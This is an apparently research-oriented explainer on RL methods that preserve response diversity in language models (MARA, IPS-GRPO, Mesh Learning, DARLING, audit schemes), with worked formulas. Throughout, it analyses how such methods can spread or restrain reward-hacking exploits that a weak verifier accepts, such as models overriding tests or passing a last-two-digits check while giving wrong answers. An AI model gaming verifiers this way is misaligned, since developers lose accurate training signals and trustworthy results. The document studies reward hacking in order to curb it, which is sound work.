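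When average entropy falls below a target, STARE gives extra weight to the least probable tokens in responses with positive advantages. Luo and colleagues used it to train 7-billion-parameter models stably for over 5,000 steps, and report accuracy 4% to 8% above DAPO and other methods on two maths competitions. The extra weight would help reinforce a rare alternative to a trait if it appeared in a correct response, but it would also help reinforce a rare exploit that the verifier accepts.

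### What the studies measured instead of traits

The closest available measurement of what these methods do to a trait is the variety of correct solution strategies. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that this variety shrank in every trained model for which a result was available. GTPO kept the smallest share but still lost only 14% to 16% of the initial variety, so another method could have preserved at most that much more. That is a modest benefit compared with the large differences in entropy. However, the result concerns useful strategies, and an unwanted trait with a reward gap might behave differently.

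*Echo Chamber* comes closer to measuring a trait, since a stronger KL penalty kept a minority format in use in some of its runs, but it didn't test the newer methods. Soubki and colleagues measured how strongly models followed hints, but with ordinary group-relative updates. Their equation for the change in a trait holds for any update, so researchers could repeat the experiment with Clip-Cov, KL-Cov or STEER and compare runs at the same accuracy to see whether hint-following grows more slowly. Comparing them after the same number of steps would be less informative, because a method could delay the habit just by slowing all learning.

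### More time to correct a trait, and more chances to find an exploit

Even delaying a trait's rise can help if someone is measuring how often the trait appears. At a trait rate of 90%, 57% of groups of eight responses still contain at least one without the trait, so a developer who notices it then can still use a penalty against it. Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring traits throughout training, and a slower rise leaves more checkpoints at which monitoring could catch a trait.

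The same exploration also gives the model more chances to find new exploits. Suppose a batch contains 2,048 responses, and greater variety makes a particular exploit appear in 1 in 10,000 responses instead of 1 in 100,000. The exploit would first appear after about 5 batches on average instead of 49. If the verifier accepts it, training can begin to reinforce it immediately. Slower updates might delay its growth, but the verifier would still accept it.

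Entropy control can't distinguish a useful rare response from a harmful one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a related limit. A method that uses only the policy and the verifier's verdicts can't guarantee that it will reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, because the training record is the same whichever accepted responses are wrong. In the paper's simulations, accepted errors still became more common under a regulariser that restrains the gradient.

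The paper also tested a small language model with a verifier that checked only the last two digits of an answer. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After GRPO training, 99.4% of responses passed, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers labelled a quarter of the accepted responses as correct or incorrect and used those labels to adjust the updates, 95.2% of responses were correct. To restrain an unwanted trait in the same way, a developer would need labels for the trait and a separate test, not used in training, to check that the trait had become rarer.

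## Methods that change which distribution training aims at

Most of the methods above slow or restrain changes to the policy. Other researchers argue that the objective itself causes collapse, and they change its target, the distribution over responses that would score highest under it.

Suppose that before training, 95% of a model's correct responses restate the question and 5% go straight to the working. If both kinds earn the same reward, the KL-penalised optimum keeps the same split. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is true for every value of the penalty coefficient $\beta$, so weakening the penalty does not increase the rarer kind's share at the optimum. They want a target distribution that gives it a larger share.

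### An early proposal to limit reinforcement

Turner and Einhorn (2023) made an early version of this argument in a forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. They objected that a trainer can reinforce the same behaviour without limit. The usual baseline is the policy's average reward, which the better of two options exceeds however often the model already chooses it. They proposed using the estimated reward of the chosen option as the baseline instead. Once that estimate is accurate, the advantage is zero and the updates stop.

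In the simplest case, each option's logit rises by its reward. Two options that start out equal and differ in reward by 1 end at 27% and 73%. This distribution is the KL-penalised optimum with a $\beta$ of 1, so a bonus of 0.01 would raise a trait's probability only from 55% to 55.2%.

The same limit applies to correct answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that solves a problem half the time would end up solving it 73% of the time. One commenter on the post similarly objected that we want near-certainty when one option is to shelve a box and the other might injure a coworker. The experiments were also inconclusive. A tiny transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma kept mixed strategies under the new rule, but the results varied between runs and seemed to drift towards random play.

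### MARA: a higher reward for unlikely good responses

GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), changes only the rewards. In each batch, the trainer finds the responses whose reward is at least a threshold $\tau$. Among these it picks an anchor $z$, the response with the highest probability under the reference model. It then gives every response $y$ above the threshold a new reward:

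$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\bar{R}/\beta}$. The second term of $\bar{R}$ cancels the reference probability, so all good responses become equally likely. If each kind in the 95-to-5 example were a single response, the rarer one would receive an extra reward of $\beta \ln 19$, or 0.0029 at a $\beta$ of 0.001. The formula also discards small reward differences among responses above the threshold, which would otherwise become exponential differences in probability.

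In one test, Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward for answering either 1 or 2. All but one of the ordinary KL-penalised runs ended up giving only one of the answers, usually 1, which had been more likely from the start. Many of the MARA runs ended with a nearly even split between the two.

The ordinary objective doesn't fully explain those collapses. Both answers earned the same reward, so the objective's optimum would have kept the starting ratio of their probabilities. Unless the model was almost certain to answer 1 before training, the training dynamics must also have contributed.

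The gains on other tasks were smaller. In chat training with Qwen3-1.7B, the average number of distinct kinds of response was 3.96 after GRPO and 4.14 and 4.62 after two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found about 4% more molecules that met the lower of two quality thresholds.

Two features of common RLVR set-ups would interfere with MARA. The first is the lack of a KL penalty, which makes $\beta$ zero and removes the extra reward. The second is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every response in a group is correct, this division would enlarge the extra reward but not the KL penalty, so training would overshoot the even split and make the rarer kind of response nearly certain. GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiments used an algorithm similar to RLOO, which is related to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

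### IPS-GRPO: dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues blame the feedback loop in which common outcomes gain from being sampled more often. Their method, IPS-GRPO (inverse probability scaling), divides each response's reward by the share of the group with the same outcome:

$$\tilde{r}_i = \frac{r_i}{\max(\hat{p}(o_i),\,\epsilon)}$$

Here $o_i$ is the outcome of response $i$, $\hat{p}(o_i)$ is the fraction of responses in the group with that outcome, and $\epsilon$ keeps the rewards for very rare outcomes from becoming enormous. The rest of GRPO is unchanged.

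If seven of eight accepted responses have outcome A, one has outcome B, and $\epsilon$ is small, each A response gets a reward of 1/(7/8) ≈ 1.14 and the B response gets 1/(1/8) = 8. Their advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, whereas ordinary GRPO would have given all eight an advantage of zero. If the group were split four to four, every response would get a reward of 2, so every advantage would be zero.

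In the idealised version, training makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Two equally rewarded outcomes end at 50% each. If one earns 1.01 and the other 1, they end at 50.2% and 49.8%, so a small bonus no longer makes one outcome nearly certain.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured the share of valid solutions that appeared in the trained model's samples. They also tested FlowRL, which trains a policy to match a distribution based on reward. The results are averages over five runs:

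| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but they depend on the settings. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the result on causal graphs was 42.0% for groups of 8, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64. The researchers describe a trade-off between bias and noise, which doesn't obviously explain the lower result for groups of 32.

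FlowRL's results show that a varied target may not be enough. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes FlowRL's weakness to reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over the policy's own responses and so provides little signal about good responses the policy has stopped producing. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this general argument, saying that a sufficiently flexible model can reach the target by minimising KL in either direction. Dymetman's toy models suggest that real models may not be flexible enough, in which case MARA could also fall short of its target.

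### Mesh Learning: several strategies that grow together

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) begin with training runs in which accuracy rises for a long time and then suddenly collapses. They group responses into strategies. Two responses belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other, and if updates on other responses affect both in nearly the same way. On maths problems, these groups roughly matched the solution methods that another model identified.

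Their first theorem is that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, concentrate almost all the probability for a problem on one strategy. With high probability, this takes far fewer updates than there are tokens in a response. That strategy then stays dominant until the number of updates reaches about one divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of one millionth, the theorem requires responses much longer than 100 tokens and much shorter than a million. It also assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1.

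The proof relies on different strategies almost never having exactly the same fitness, which is the average push they receive from updates across all the training problems. The theorem therefore covers strategies that grow at different rates and doesn't settle what happens to a trait that is exactly tied.

According to a second theorem, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies across a test set to reach a given accuracy, and this number grows with accuracy. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that concentration must eventually destroy accuracy is less convincing, because the bound contains an unspecified constant and a policy with one reliable strategy per problem could still answer every problem correctly. The small models in *Echo Chamber*, for example, mostly settled on one format without losing accuracy.

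The third theorem explains why a fixed KL penalty can fail. If the difference in reward between the best strategy and the second best is large enough compared with $\beta$, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy, through the same exponential effect that turns a small bonus into near-certainty. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, a reward difference of 0.075 would take a strategy from 5% to about 99%. A KL penalty still preserves variety if its coefficient is large compared with the reward difference.

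To prevent the collapse, Mesh Learning first uses another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to generate four suggested solution methods for each training problem. The policy writes a separate set of responses for each suggestion and must judge whether the method suits the problem. After training, the policy has to propose a method itself.

The second part is a regulariser that balances how fast the strategies grow. For each strategy $i$, the trainer averages the log-probability of its correct responses under the current policy, $z_i$, and under the reference model, $z_i^{\text{ref}}$. It then adds a penalty based on

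$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{uniform}\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z - z^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Mesh Learning's penalty is zero when every strategy's log-probability has grown by the same amount. Otherwise it slows the strategies that have grown fastest and helps those that have fallen behind. It measures growth from the reference model, so two strategies that start at 95% and 5% can stay there without penalty. In this respect Mesh Learning is closer to the ordinary KL-penalised optimum than to MARA or IPS-GRPO.

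On the AIME 2026 maths competition, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best of the other methods, a difference of four problems out of 30. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it scored 56.4% with Mesh Learning and 52.2% with DAPO. Ordinary GRPO still scored 43.3% on AIME 2026 when given the same strategy suggestions, so the suggestions alone don't explain the gain.

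Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. For each response $i$ in a group, let $v_i$ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's logits. The index is

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\big\|\sum_i v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

The index is about 1 when the gradients are unrelated and equals the group size when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above normal for two models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index passed this threshold early, well before accuracy collapsed. But the index adds up gradients over whole responses, so a trait that depends on one choice would probably barely affect it, just as such a trait would barely affect average entropy.

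### Rewards for being different from the group

A more direct approach is to reward responses for differing from others in the group. Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, uses a classifier to identify which responses mean the same thing. The trainer then multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it. If all eight responses in a group are correct and seven of them mean the same thing, each of those seven earns 1/7 and the eighth earns 1.

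On NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct answers among ten samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. The DARLING-trained model's win rate on a chat benchmark was 55.2%, 6.5 points higher than the GRPO-trained model's.

A model can exploit a diversity reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that being different is much easier than being right, especially on hard problems. It therefore caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct answers. This stops the model from trading accuracy for variety, but an exploit that the verifier accepts would still earn the diversity reward.

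*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* works out where a policy settles under a diversity bonus. Suppose each response earns a quality reward $f(y)$ plus $\lambda$ times the share of the other responses that give a different answer. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's average update leads to the policy

$$\pi(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{f(y)-\nu}{2\kappa\lambda}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

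where $K$ is the group size and the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers of equal quality get equal shares. When two answers both keep some probability, their shares differ by the difference in quality divided by $2\kappa\lambda$, so a small reward gap has a proportional effect instead of an exponential one. With groups of eight and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, a gap of 0.01 gives shares of 55.8% and 44.2%. But a gap of 0.086 or more still gives the better answer everything.

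GRPO also weakens the bonus, because it subtracts the group's average reward and a response that differs from the others raises their bonuses as well as its own. With two responses per group, the bonuses cancel, so $\kappa$ is zero and the best answer takes over however large $\lambda$ is. With eight, GRPO keeps only 3/7 of the bonus's intended weight. The paper's alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward and keeps the full weight.

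The formula predicted real training closely. In 12 runs with a 9-billion-parameter model, the differences between predicted and actual probabilities added up to at most 0.018 per run. A separate test used groups of eight and a reward with the same structure as DARLING's. The number of distinct answers fell from 4.33 to 3.51 with GRPO but rose to 4.55 with Team-GRPO. Li and colleagues also trained with groups of eight, yet diversity rose slightly. They used a different model and distance measure, so how well a diversity reward works under GRPO seems to depend on such details.

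### What equal shares do to a trait

None of these studies tracked an unwanted trait that the verifier accepts, so the next table uses the formulas to calculate what training would aim for. It shows the target share of a kind of response that makes up 5% of correct responses before training. The calculation assumes that the method recognises exactly two accepted kinds and, for MARA, that each contains the same number of possible responses. In the last column, the rarer kind also receives a bonus of 0.01.

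| Method | Rarer kind's share with equal rewards | Share with a bonus of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta$ = 0.001 | 5% | 99.9% |
| MARA | 50% | 50% |
| IPS-GRPO | 50% | 50.2% |
| Diversity bonus, $\lambda$ = 0.1, groups of eight | 50% | 55.8% |

If the 95% majority is an unwanted habit, equal shares make it much less common. They also limit an exploit that ordinary training would have made nearly universal. But if the unwanted behaviour is the 5% minority, the same methods make it ten times as common. For example, if a model overrides a test in 5% of its accepted programs, IPS-GRPO would aim for 50%, whereas ordinary training without a reward gap would ideally leave the rate at 5%. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable behaviour if the reward doesn't penalise it.

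The exploit's share also depends on how many kinds of solution the training method recognises. With four honest solutions and one exploit, equal shares would give the exploit 20%. With one honest solution and nine versions of the exploit counted separately, exploits would make up 90%.

Real training may miss these targets. IPS-GRPO normally keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges a tiny bonus in any evenly split group. If every response is correct and each group contains eight responses, the balance calculated over all possible splits is about 57% instead of 50.2%, whatever the size of the bonus.

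When all the sampled responses in a group are of one kind, these methods don't push the model towards equal shares. Like a penalty, they therefore work best before a trait has become fixed.

### What counts as a different outcome

IPS-GRPO can balance two kinds of response only if its definition of an outcome separates them. In maths, the natural definition is the final answer. In the group of eight answers to "What is 17 × 24?", three responses gave 408, so each would earn 1/(3/8) ≈ 2.67 instead of 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this increase, so the advantages are still +1.29 for correct responses and −0.77 for incorrect ones. For a problem with one correct answer, IPS-GRPO is therefore identical to ordinary GRPO, and it does nothing to stop the model from restating the question every time.

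An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows the same limitation. In the grid world where ordinary GRPO settled on the outcome with more paths, IPS-GRPO kept both outcomes at similar frequencies, but the policy still settled on a few of the paths to each. A path resembles a trait because the reward depends only on where the path ends.

DARLING depends on its classifier in the same way. The classifier may well treat two solutions as equivalent if they differ only in whether they restate the question, and then neither earns any reward for the difference. Mesh Learning balances the four solution methods that DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests, so a habit that appears equally often in all four would be unaffected.

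MARA doesn't need such a definition, because it treats every distinct text as a separate response. But its target therefore gives more total probability to kinds of response that can be written in more ways. For example, if three acceptable responses restated the question and one didn't, giving all four equal probability would mean restating it 75% of the time.

Length makes this problem worse. At 0.3 nats per token, a typical response of 1,000 tokens has a log-probability of about −300, and one of 2,000 tokens about −600. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, MARA would give the longer response 0.3 more reward if both were correct. It could therefore encourage needlessly long responses. Its tests used one-digit answers, so they couldn't have detected this effect.

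### Adding a check that can see the trait

To control a trait, a developer needs a program or another model that recognises it, like the scoring function Soubki and colleagues use to define a trait. If the trait is a harmless style, such as restating the question, the developer could define each outcome by both the answer and the style, so that "408, question restated" and "408, question not restated" count separately. IPS-GRPO would then aim for an even split between them.

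The developer could also choose a different split and reward the policy for matching it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* analyses such a reward and finds that GRPO exaggerates the majority. By the paper's formula, a 60/40 target would lead to a 73/27 split with groups of eight and a 100/0 split with groups of two. Team-GRPO would reach the intended split.

An exploit shouldn't have a guaranteed share at all, so the check has to change its reward. Checking every response may be expensive, and *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes ways to check only some of the responses that the ordinary verifier accepts. In one design, the trainer audits each accepted response with probability $q$. If accepted responses earn $a$ and exploits should earn $c$, an exploit that the audit catches receives

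$$a + \frac{c-a}{q}$$

With $a = 1$, $c = 0$ and an audit rate of one in ten, an exploit receives −9 if it is caught and 1 otherwise. Its average reward is therefore zero, the same as if the trainer had audited everything. The average update also matches that of a full audit, provided the trainer leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.
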